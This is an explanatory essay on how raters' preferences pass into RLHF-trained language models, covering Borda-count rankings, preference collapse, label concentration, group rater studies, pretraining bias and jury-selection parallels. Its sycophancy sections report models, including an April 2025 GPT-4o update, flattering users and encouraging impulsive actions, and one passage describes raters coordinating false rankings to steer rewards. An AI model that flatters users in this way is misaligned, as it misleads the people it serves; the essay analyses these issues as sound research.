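Suppose raters compare three replies to a user who admits to shoplifting: a lenient one, a firm one and a harsh one. Sixty per cent rank the lenient reply first, the firm one second and the harsh one last. The other 40 per cent rank the firm reply first, the harsh one second and the lenient one last. If raters compare every pair of replies equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.55 for firm, 1.24 for lenient and 0 for harsh.

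| Pair | Raters who prefer the first reply | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient or firm | 60% | 42% |
| Lenient or harsh | 60% | 78% |
| Firm or harsh | 100% | 82% |

No set of scores can match all three pairs. Everyone prefers firm to harsh, so firm should score far above harsh. Most raters prefer lenient to firm, so lenient should score slightly above firm and therefore far above harsh, but only 60% of raters prefer lenient to harsh. The scores that best fit the three pairs overall put firm above lenient, even though most raters prefer lenient.

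Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores will always rank outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count here is the sum of the shares of raters who prefer it to each of its rivals. The lenient reply gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, the firm reply gets 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and the harsh one gets 0.4 + 0 = 0.4.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the scores rank outputs by their actual wins. At the best fit, each output's predicted wins must add up to its actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. In the table, lenient's 42% and 78% add up to the same total as its two 60% shares. An output with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins. Shirali and colleagues show that the same ranking results from direct preference optimisation, a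 popular method that trains on the choices without a separate reward model.

Firm is a defensible winner because every rater ranks it first or second, while 40% rank lenient last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as rewarding broad acceptability over narrower, stronger support, and they note the classic complaint that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones and the rest slightly prefer medium. Medium wins, although its average value is the lowest of the three. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution, however, that giving strong feelings their full weight could be dangerous, because it would let the most extreme users steer the model.

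### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

If the developer drops the harsh reply from the comparisons, the lenient reply wins with 60%. No rater ranked the harsh reply first, yet including it changes which of the other two wins. If lenient and firm replies appear equally often, the firm reply wins whenever harsh replies make up more than a fifth of those drawn for comparison. Someone who wanted a sterner chatbot could therefore get one from the same raters by showing them more harsh replies.

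The tipping point can be much lower. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups of users have different favourites, and raising a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. They found similar sensitivity when they applied the theory to a survey of 5,101 Americans about how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, though Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons changed the winner.

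Developers usually draw the outputs from a language model, which may produce one idea in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues warn that these near-duplicates can shift the scores. If the model paraphrases the harsh reply five times and each of the others once, the harsh reply's share would rise well above a fifth, even if no one intended it.

Raters could also exploit the rule. If just over a third of the lenient group falsely ranked harsh above firm, firm's Borda count would drop below 1.2 and lenient would win. The danger is probably minor with ordinary paid raters, who see one pair at a time and don't know which outputs are close rivals, but an organised group might manage it.

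The Borda result assumes unlimited data and a score that can take any value for each output. A real reward model has to score unfamiliar outputs by their resemblance to rated ones, which adds errors. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that if the score must be a weighted sum of an output's features, even the best-fitting score can rank B above A when every rater prefers A. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with a tally of contests won, and by that tally lenient would beat firm two to one.

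### How training amplifies a small majority

The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs with high scores. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its original behaviour, partly because the scores are unreliable for strange text. If this training works perfectly, the result is

new probability of an output ∝ original probability × exp(r / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 55% of choices favour a firm reply over a lenient one. The fitted gap in reward is ln(55/45), or 0.2. With β = 0.1, the firm reply's odds rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the two replies began equally likely, the model now gives the firm one about 88% of the time and the lenient one about 12%.

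The next table shows how often the trained model would give the firm reply for different values of β and different shares of raters' choices.

| β | 51% of choices favour firm | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Only β = 1 preserves the raters' split. At β = 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, which has a large effect on imprinting. If a new group of raters chose the firm reply 45% of the time instead of 55%, the model's use of it would fall from 88% to 12%, so a 10-point change in the ratings would produce a 76-point change in behaviour. The amplification is strongest where raters are almost evenly split, which is also where a small difference in who does the rating can reverse the majority.

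*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme result preference collapse, in which the trained model virtually disregards minority preferences. Without a penalty for diverging from the starting model, a 51% majority is enough to make the trained model give the majority's answer every time.

They also show that collapse can come from the original model. Suppose it gives the firm reply 1% of the time and the lenient one 99%. If 55% of raters' choices favour the firm reply and β is 1, the trained model still gives that reply only 1.2% of the time. At β = 0.1 the figure rises to 7%, so the original model's leaning still outweighs the raters' majority. Lowering β weakens the penalty for departing from the original model, but it can also exaggerate the raters' preference. No single value of β would reproduce the raters' 55%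 both here and on a question where the two replies began equally likely. A β of about 0.042 would give 55% here but 99% on the other question.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsided starting points in two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They generated two random answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. One was often vastly more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. But this doesn't show that the original models' views were one-sided. An answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces of text, so a long answer is almost always far less probable than a short one, even when both make the same point. To measure whether opinion had collapsed, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that express each view.

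The formula also describes perfect training, which developers don't achieve in practice. They often stop training early, which limits both kinds of distortion, but Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early can't remove them.

### How much users can lose

Ranking outputs by Borda count might still serve users well on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss:

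distortion = best achievable average value ÷ average value under the trained model.

A distortion of 2 means that users get half the value they could have had. Each person assigns each output a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between outputs according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A number k sets how consistently people choose the output they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but it is unrelated to the penalty above.) At k = 5, a person picks an output valued at 1 over an output valued at 0 about 99% of the time. If the values differ by only 0.2, they pick the better output about 73% of the time.

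Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose 20% of users value a detailed answer at 1 and each of several short answers at 0. The other 80% value the detailed answer at 0 and each short one at 0.1. With k = 5, the first group nearly always chooses the detailed answer, but the second chooses a short one only 62% of the time because its members barely care which they get. Together, the two groups split almost exactly 50/50 on every pair of answers, so the data doesn't show that the detailed answer has a higher average value (0.2) than the short ones (0.08).

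Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is about 2.5 when k is 5. For the Borda count, they show that the worst case grows at least in proportion to k, and at most in proportion to k². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, close most of this gap by proving that the Borda count's distortion is never more than twice the formula above, or about 5.1 when k is 5. In the worst case, then, users would get about a fifth of the achievable value.

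Alipour and Goyal take this as support for Borda-style methods. Older theory assumes that voters always choose the option they value more, and under that assumption the Borda count's distortion has no limit. Here it has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of outputs, whereas choosing the output that the most people rank first can do far worse.

Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k when the trained model must stay close to the original one. The shoplifting example helps to explain why. If most comparisons include a harsh reply, the scores of the firm and lenient replies depend mainly on how each does against the harsh one. But if the original model hardly ever gives harsh replies and the penalty keeps them rare, the trained model has to choose between firm and lenient replies using scores that barely reflect which kind people prefer. Another training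 rule, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the lowest distortion that the formula allows even under this constraint.

All these figures are worst cases designed to make the method do badly, so they don't show how much users of actual chatbots lose. They also depend on treating one person's 0.5 as worth the same as another's, and not everyone thinks such comparisons make sense. Even a low distortion would protect only the average, so a small group could still do badly.

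A more basic objection is that a single ranking may not exist. Most raters might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no scores can represent such a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, under very general preferences, a cycle among the outputs becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. Real preferences are usually more orderly. If raters differ only in how severe they think a reply should be, and like each reply less the further it is from their ideal, majority cycles are impossible. The shoplifting example fits this pattern, so differences in severity alone can make the fitted scores differ from the majority's preferences, even without a cycle.

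### Influence follows labels, not people

In all these examples, each rater counts equally, but the fitting procedure counts choices. If rater i supplies n_i choices on a pair and prefers the firm reply with probability p_i, the pooled share is

(n_1 p_1 + n_2 p_2 + …) / (n_1 + n_2 + …).

A person who labels a hundred times as much has a hundred times the weight.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic report that their roughly 20 most prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they approved. They did not select for agreement with their own judgements, and the workers agreed with them only about 63% of the time.

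How people were paid also affected whose choices counted most. Anthropic's regular group had about 30 people, half from a site that paid by the task and half from one where Anthropic could pay by the hour. The half paid by the task supplied 80 to 85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week. If quick, decisive people do more tasks under this scheme, paying by the task gives their dispositions extra weight.

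Anthropic also discarded comparisons that a worker marked with the weakest available preference. A hesitant rater would therefore contribute fewer usable labels than a confident one who did the same number of tasks.

Bai and colleagues later surveyed 115 of their occasional workers and 28 regular ones. None of the regular workers reported being 55 or older, compared with 16% of the occasional workers. With so few people, this difference could partly be due to chance, but a developer who described the raters by counting each person equally would overstate how much older people had shaped the model.

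Suppose 143 people worked on the data, with 20 of them supplying 80% of it in equal shares and the other 123 splitting the rest equally. Each of the 20 would have about 25 times as much influence as each of the others. Personal leanings would average out only about as well as they would among 31 people who contributed equally.

This matters more once training amplifies the result. Suppose people's chances of preferring a firm reply average 50% across the population, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the pooled share preferring the firm reply were one standard error too high by chance, it would be 51.7% for 143 equal contributors and 53.6% for the uneven group. At β = 0.1, the trained model would give the firm reply 66% of the time in the first case and 81% in the second, even though the population has no overall preference.

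Some topics depend on even fewer people. Anthropic's workers wrote their own messages to the model, so they chose the subjects as well as the answers. If only one worker asked about gambling debts, that person's taste would be the only direct evidence on how to discuss them. Bai and colleagues' figures are from 2022, and their report gives no reason to think that every developer's labels are so concentrated. Still, a large number of raters means little unless the developer also reports how many labels each one gave.

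### Which dispositions cancel out

Raters' independent leanings cancel out when their ratings are pooled. If half of the raters prefer the firm reply 90% of the time and the other half prefer it 10% of the time, the pooled share is exactly 50%, and training doesn't change the balance between the two replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each rater's view of an output is the output's average value across raters plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every output, the fitted scores rank outputs by average value, provided that the distribution isn't too unusual. When a finite number of raters contribute equally, the remaining deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of raters.

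Adding more raters does not cancel out a leaning they all share. If every rater prefers the firm reply 55% of the time because they all like firmness, the expected result is the same for ten raters as for ten thousand, and the larger group only makes it more certain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies this reasoning to sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. It traces the habit to raters' preferences and shows how training can amplify it. The theory already assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so adding raters with the same taste for flattery would not help.

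Combining ratings preserves useful agreement in the same way. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that if all users prefer safe to unsafe behaviour, a single reward model will learn that preference. But it may also learn the particular aims of whoever supplied the most data.

General harshness in marking doesn't affect training on comparisons, even if every rater shares it, because it lowers the scores of both replies equally. A preference for harsh replies does affect training, because it changes one reply's score more than the other's.

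Raters' independent leanings can also affect what a model learns when they vary more for some outputs than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case with outputs numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone values an output at its number. Above 0.8, half of the raters value it at twice its number and the other half at nothing, so its average value is still its number. By average value, the output at 0.9 should rank above the one at 0.7. But its Borda count, expressed as the average share of comparisons it wins, is only 0.5, compared with 0.8 for the output at 0.7, and their model's learned scores closely followed the Borda counts. Disagreement that cancels out on average can therefore still lower a model's scores for the outputs that raters disagree about.

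## Whether trained models take on their raters' dispositions

In theory, a model should pick up a leaning that its raters share. Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) by training the same models on feedback from different groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five of a language model's replies to prompts about gender. This model had no safety filtering, so some replies were offensive. Participants rated each reply on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

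### The same models with different raters

The researchers fine-tuned seven open models separately on each group's ratings, using direct preference optimisation. The two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers, scoring toxicity from 0 to 1 and marking emotional awareness as present or absent.

| Comparison | Measure | Average difference |
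|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative raters | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male raters | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more answers in every 100 counted as emotionally aware. If around half of all answers counted as aware, a user would have to compare well over 1,000 answers from each model to detect the difference reliably.

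The differences look larger next to the total effect of training. Compared with the untrained models, training on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242 and raised emotional awareness by 0.083. Using women as raters instead of men changed toxicity by about a seventh as much as training did, and using liberals instead of conservatives changed emotional awareness by more than half as much. Replacing the rating form's five-point scale with a yes or no weakened the reduction in toxicity by 0.044, a larger change than switching between male and female raters made.

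All three group differences were statistically significant and consistent across the seven models. But the models all learned from the same people, so their agreement doesn't show that other conservatives or other women would have had the same effect. Only 208 participants were conservative and only 138 were Black. Although the groups being compared supplied equal numbers of ratings, they may also have differed in age, country or education, any of which could have contributed to the results.

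Members of each group often disagreed with one another. Their agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from raters contradicting themselves, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in other datasets. Many conservatives would probably disagree with the model trained on conservative feedback.

Ali and colleagues found no sign that a rater group's influence on one measure spread to the other. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings were no more emotionally aware than those trained on men's, but this test was too weak to reveal much. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, so if the gender gap had spread in the same proportion, it would have been only about 0.01. The opposite test is more informative, because training on everyone's ratings of emotional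 awareness reduced toxicity by about 0.15. At that proportion, the gap between liberal and conservative raters should have produced a toxicity gap of nearly 0.09, but the researchers found no significant difference.

### Why lenient raters produced lower scores

Conservatives gave the replies higher marks for emotional awareness than liberals did, yet models trained on conservative feedback scored lower than those trained on liberal feedback. Ali and colleagues report that conservatives rated replies as 27% more emotionally aware, but their statistics show 27% higher odds of giving a higher rating, which is a smaller difference. Black raters also gave higher marks for emotional awareness than white raters, and models trained on Black raters' feedback scored lower.

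The likely reason is that this kind of training depends on which reply a rater scores higher, not on how high the scores are. If one reply is warm and another merely polite, a strict rater might give them 5 and 3, which teaches the model to be warm. A lenient rater might give both a 5, and the model then learns nothing about the difference. This also fits the gender results, in which women judged toxicity more strictly than men and the models trained on their ratings were less toxic.

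The grader could also have caused the reversal. If GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness more as liberals do, models trained by liberals will score higher even if conservatives would prefer those trained by conservatives. Ali and colleagues checked the grader against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but the experts may rate it that way too. Asking liberals and conservatives to rate both sets of models would help separate the two explanations.

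### How much the treatment of disagreement matters

Raters gave different ratings to the same reply in about 85% of cases. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling this disagreement, using all raters' toxicity ratings. The number of labels in the table is calculated from their figures.

| Method | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
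| Average the ratings | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Use the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous replies | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that discarding it weakens training. But the unanimous set was about a twentieth of the size of the full set, and a model trained on so few examples would probably change little whatever they contained. A fair test would compare that model with one trained on 260 labels drawn at random.

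Averaging may have done better than using the most common rating because each reply had only about three raters. The scale had five points, so often no rating was more common than the others. If three people gave a reply 2, 3 and 5, the researchers chose one of those ratings at random, whereas the average would be 3 after rounding. This may be why the "majority" result is so close to the result for a single rater. With 30 raters per reply, or only two possible answers, majority voting might do much better. The amount of data can't explain the difference between the two methods, since both produced one label per reply.

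### Whether traits pass through neutral conversations

Ali and colleagues asked people about toxicity and then measured toxicity. It's harder to establish whether a model can pick up a disposition from ratings on unrelated subjects, such as whether a model trained on American raters' choices between answers about cooking would also adopt American views on immigration.

An AI model can also take on another model's dispositions. In 2025, researchers made one model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. The effect disappeared when the two models were built from different starting models, so it's a poor guide to what happens with human raters, who share no starting model with the AI.

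Two researchers tried a human version in a small, informal experiment. They used the PRISM ratings of chatbots' answers and kept only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They trained four copies of a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on about 600 choices by raters from a single country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). They compared the models' answers to international survey questions with those of people in each country.

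The models did not adopt their raters' national opinions. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models matched opinion in their raters' countries about 0.02 better than opinion in the other three. The Chilean and Mexican models matched opinion in their raters' countries slightly worse. None of these differences was statistically reliable. All four models were closest to American and British opinion, which suggests that the starting model had more influence than the raters.

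The researchers did find small differences in style. The American model used more colons and the British one more question marks. Three of 22 stylistic features differed reliably, when about one would be expected to by chance. A program that tried to identify the model from its style was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers didn't train two models on separate samples of American raters, so these differences may have nothing to do with nationality.

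The experiment used only a few hundred choices and a tiny model, which may be too little to pass on an opinion, so its null result doesn't rule out the effect in a commercial system. But the result also gives no reason to believe the effect exists.

### How the question can make raters severe

A model can also become harsher because of how its developers word their questions to raters, even if the raters' dispositions stay the same. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for an apartment building and rules for an online forum. They gave some participants the code and asked whether a picture or comment broke it. They asked others only about the facts, such as whether a dog was large, and themselves counted a violation if any of three forbidden features was present. Each code had 2,000 items, and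 20 people judged each item under each condition.

The two methods should logically give the same result, but the one in which people answered only the factual questions identified more violations. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Telling people the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, did not remove the difference.

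Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If people wrongly said yes to each factual question 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items would count as violations. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because people judging violations were also less likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that a mistake about a fact seems harmless, while a false accusation could hurt someone. In the threshold formula, treating a false accusation as twice as bad as a missed violation, instead of equally bad, raises the threshold from 50% to 67%.

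The models reproduced this difference, with those trained on the factual answers wrongly reporting violations more often than those trained on direct judgements. Because the models learned from yes-or-no labels rather than comparisons, general harshness did not cancel out. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. For the forum rules, changing the question improved accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

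The models were classifiers, not chatbots, and the study did not measure the raters' personalities, but it is still some of the clearest evidence that models trained on harsher labels make harsher judgments. It also means that a developer who finds a model too harsh should check the question the raters were asked before blaming the raters.

### Sycophancy and other shared tastes

Comparing groups of raters can't reveal a disposition that nearly everyone has. Sycophancy may come from such a disposition, since most people like to hear that they are right. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose replies that matched the user's views.

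More recent evidence suggests that this taste is weak and often reasonable. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large sets of human choices: those of Anthropic's paid workers (HH-RLHF), votes by ordinary users (Chatbot Arena), and choices by people in five countries (Community Alignment). An AI grader judged how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose the reply that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

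| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

When the two replies in HH-RLHF differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time. Even a modest preference can matter once training amplifies it. Much of the preference for agreement occurred where the user was right, and a rater who prefers a reply that confirms a correct fact isn't rewarding flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model might still learn from such choices to associate agreement in general with reward.

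Chatbot Arena's users strongly favoured replies that agreed with invalid moral or personal claims, while Community Alignment's raters slightly disfavoured them. The groups' dispositions may differ, but they also saw different replies and had different tasks. People may think about what is pleasant to read when voting for a favourite chatbot, and about what is right when taking part in a study of values.

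Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found sources of sycophancy that don't involve human raters. They trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a judge whose instructions played those values down. Adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average across 14 models, with no further training.

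The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

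The case supports the idea that a model can learn a taste its raters share, but it was not a controlled test, because OpenAI changed several things at once. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. The thumbs-up ratings came only from users who chose to give them, who may not have been typical.

OpenAI's checks failed partly because they relied on the same taste for agreement that had shaped the model's training. Before the release, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt something was slightly off, but the company released the update because of the users' response. If people who enjoy agreement train a model and similar people then test it, good test results don't show that the model is free of flattery.

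Raters may also pass on a taste for certain words. Language models are known for overusing words such as "delve" and "intricate". Juzek and Ward (2025) compared models to find words that Meta's Llama might have learned to overuse from human feedback. They then imitated the rating process and found that participants consistently preferred versions of a text that contained some of these words. The experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison, because developers make other changes in the same period, such as training on example answers, that could also affect word choice. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters and users may expect different vocabulary. If so, a word that impresses a rater who sees it a few times could irritate someone who reads the model's answers every day.

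### Whether the leaning was there before the raters

A model that shares its raters' views may have learned them in pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns from text, rather than from the raters. The reward model also usually starts as a copy of a language model, so it may have leanings before it is trained on any human choices.

It is hard to tell whether a model's political bias comes from its raters. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave reward models 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Three models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave the left-wing statements higher average scores. Left-leaning raters are a plausible explanation.

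The researchers then trained other reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using material such as science questions and everyday facts. They removed the little political content they found. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still favoured left-wing statements, and larger models usually leaned further left. A left-wing lean can therefore appear without any rater expressing a political preference.

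This doesn't prove that the lean came from pretraining, and Fulay and colleagues leave the cause open. They checked whether true statements and left-wing statements shared a writing style, and found this a likely explanation for only one of the four datasets. Another AI model wrote the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual. The lean was strong on climate and trade unions, but the models favoured right-wing statements on tax.

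*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared the scores of seven reward models with Americans' survey answers. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models (an average correlation of 0.67). The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

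If each model had mainly absorbed its own raters' views, the models might have differed more. Similar pretraining could explain the shared order, but so could similar preference data, and three of the seven models came from the same developer. The measure may also have contributed, because a reward model that gave every answer nearly the same score would look closest to the most divided groups, even if it had no views like theirs.

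The strongest evidence that pretraining shapes reward models' values comes from *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). The team built reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma with the same human preference data and training settings, then used them to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built from Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built from Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love". The original language models already differed in the same way.

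Training on human choices narrowed the gap but did not always close it. With about 77,000 choices, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed much the same. With roughly 100,000, the Llama and Gemma models came close together, but models built from a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. Another team's reward models showed a large gap after more than 630,000 choices, although their training method may have helped preserve the original values. One-word answers are a narrow test, and nobody knows whether longer advice would show gaps of the same size.

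Pretraining can't explain the differences Ali and colleagues found between models trained on different groups' ratings, because they compared versions of the same starting models. But it can explain a leaning that all the versions share, such as the closeness to American and British opinion in the four-country experiment. Their group comparisons used only about 1,000 ratings or fewer from each group, so raters might have more influence at a company that collects hundreds of thousands. To measure the influence of pretraining and raters together, researchers would have to train several starting models on ratings from several groups, and repeat the training with new people from each group. Until someone does this, a developer whose model leans left can't conclude that its raters do, and replacing them might leave much of the lean in place.

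## Choosing and preparing the people who judge

Replacing overseers or raters helps only if an organisation can tell which ones to replace. Suppose a court wants less severe overseers, so it gives applicants a questionnaire on a trait that correlates 0.2 with severity and turns away the 10% with the highest scores. That correlation is about as strong as the one between legal authoritarianism and jurors' verdicts.

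### What a screening questionnaire can do

If the scores follow a bell curve, the effect takes three steps to calculate:

1. The top tenth of applicants score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average.
2. The average for all applicants is 0, so the other nine tenths must average −(0.1 × 1.755) / 0.9, or −0.195.
3. Each standard deviation of the trait goes with only 0.2 standard deviations of severity, so the remaining applicants' average severity is 0.2 × −0.195, or about −0.04.

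A fall of 0.04 standard deviations in average severity is tiny. If 1,000 people applied, the court would turn away only about 17 of the 100 most severe. The spread of severity would shrink by less than 1%, so the overseer a defendant got would matter almost as much as before. Even turning away half the applicants would lower average severity by only 0.16 standard deviations.

### Lawyers who choose jurors

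American trial lawyers can use peremptory challenges to dismiss a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. Normally nobody learns how the dismissed jurors would have voted. For *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict*, Zeisel and Diamond (1978) asked dismissed jurors in 12 criminal trials at a federal court in Illinois to stay, watch the trial and vote. They used these votes and the real jurors' first votes to reconstruct the jury that would have sat without any challenges. They then estimated its chance of convicting, using earlier data on how first votes turn into verdicts.

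In seven trials, the challenges changed the chance of conviction by 8 percentage points or less. In the other five, they lowered it by 13 to 72 points. The largest drop, from 84% to 12%, was in the trial of a politician accused of extortion, whom the real jury acquitted.

Zeisel and Diamond also scored each side's lawyers from −100, for dismissing as many friendly jurors as possible, to +100, for dismissing as many hostile ones as possible. Defence lawyers averaged +17. Prosecutors averaged −0.5, so as a group they did no better than if they had dismissed jurors at random. Individual scores ranged from −62 to +62, but the high scores don't prove skill, because replacing five or six jurors at random would also change a jury's vote, sometimes by a lot. The researchers also had to estimate some of the votes.

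When two opposing sides help choose who judges, their choices can cancel out. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (2009) examined 277 civil trials and found that lawyers' challenges were related to jurors' race and ethnicity, but that the opposing challenges left the overall make-up of juries unchanged. A company that chooses its own overseers or raters has no opponent to offset any bias in its choices.

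### Asking people about their own bias

Lawyers may choose badly partly because they learn so little about jurors. Many American courts ask prospective jurors only a few general questions, such as whether they have been involved in a lawsuit and whether anything would stop them from being fair. Salerno, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation*, tested such questions on 2,041 people recruited online, who each judged a civil case. Some participants answered no questions beforehand, some answered a minimal set, and others answered an extended set about their attitudes to lawsuits, the parties and the relevant law. Answers to most of the extended questions predicted participants' decisions, but demographics and answers to the minimal questions did not.

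Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, a law firm's summary of an earlier draft, reports that the minimal questions explained 0.6% of the variation in verdicts and the extended ones explained 20%. The few people who admitted to a bias were no more biased than the rest. Some of the 20% may be due to chance, because the more questions there are, the more likely it is that some answers will correlate with the verdicts by accident.

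Taken at face value, 20% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. If half of all jurors would find for the defendant, turning away the 10% whom the questionnaire rates as most inclined to do so would reduce that share to about 46%. With a correlation of 0.2, it would fall to 48%. A good questionnaire is therefore much better than a poor one, but an employer would still have to reject many people to change the average substantially.

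Rejecting many people can favor one side. According to a review of the draft in the online law journal Jotwell, 42% of participants gave answers suggesting that they might have trouble following the law, and the minimal questions would have missed them. On average, these people awarded $852,932 less than participants in general. If a court removed them all, the remaining jurors would award more money, so the screening would not be neutral between the two sides, though it may still be right if the law requires it.

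When a juror admits a bias, American judges often ask the juror to set it aside. Salerno and colleagues also tested this request and found that it did not reduce the influence of participants' attitudes on their decisions, but did lead participants to report being less biased. An employer who asks overseers to promise impartiality might likewise make them more confident that they are impartial without making them fairer.

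### Screening that shifts a whole panel

In American death penalty cases, courts remove prospective jurors who say they would never vote for execution. The same jury usually decides guilt and then punishment, so this screening, called death qualification, also affects who decides guilt.

In *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984) studied 288 Californians eligible for jury service, having excluded anyone who said they could not decide guilt fairly in a capital case. Of the 288, 258 would consider voting for the death penalty and 30 never would. Participants watched a two-and-a-half-hour re-enactment of a real trial over a stabbing, then chose a verdict of first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter or not guilty.

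Among those who would consider the death penalty, 77.9% voted guilty of some offence, compared with 53.3% of those who would never impose it. After an hour's discussion in juries of 12, the figures were 86.3% and 65.5%. Favouring the death penalty was the best predictor of a harsh first vote, although the correlation was only 0.19.

Removing the 30 people who would never vote for death raised the share of guilty votes from 75.3% to 77.9%, a much smaller difference than the gap between those people and the rest of the group. But death qualification pushes toward conviction in every capital trial, so its effects don't cancel out as those of opposing lawyers can.

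When Cowan and colleagues asked how probable guilt must be to justify a conviction, both groups answered about 86%. But they differed in how far they believed the prosecution. Those who would consider the death penalty rated a police eyewitness's believability at 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, while the others rated it at 4.2. In the threshold model, this suggests that the groups differed more in their estimate of p than in their threshold. However, they rated the witnesses after voting, so they may partly have been justifying their votes.

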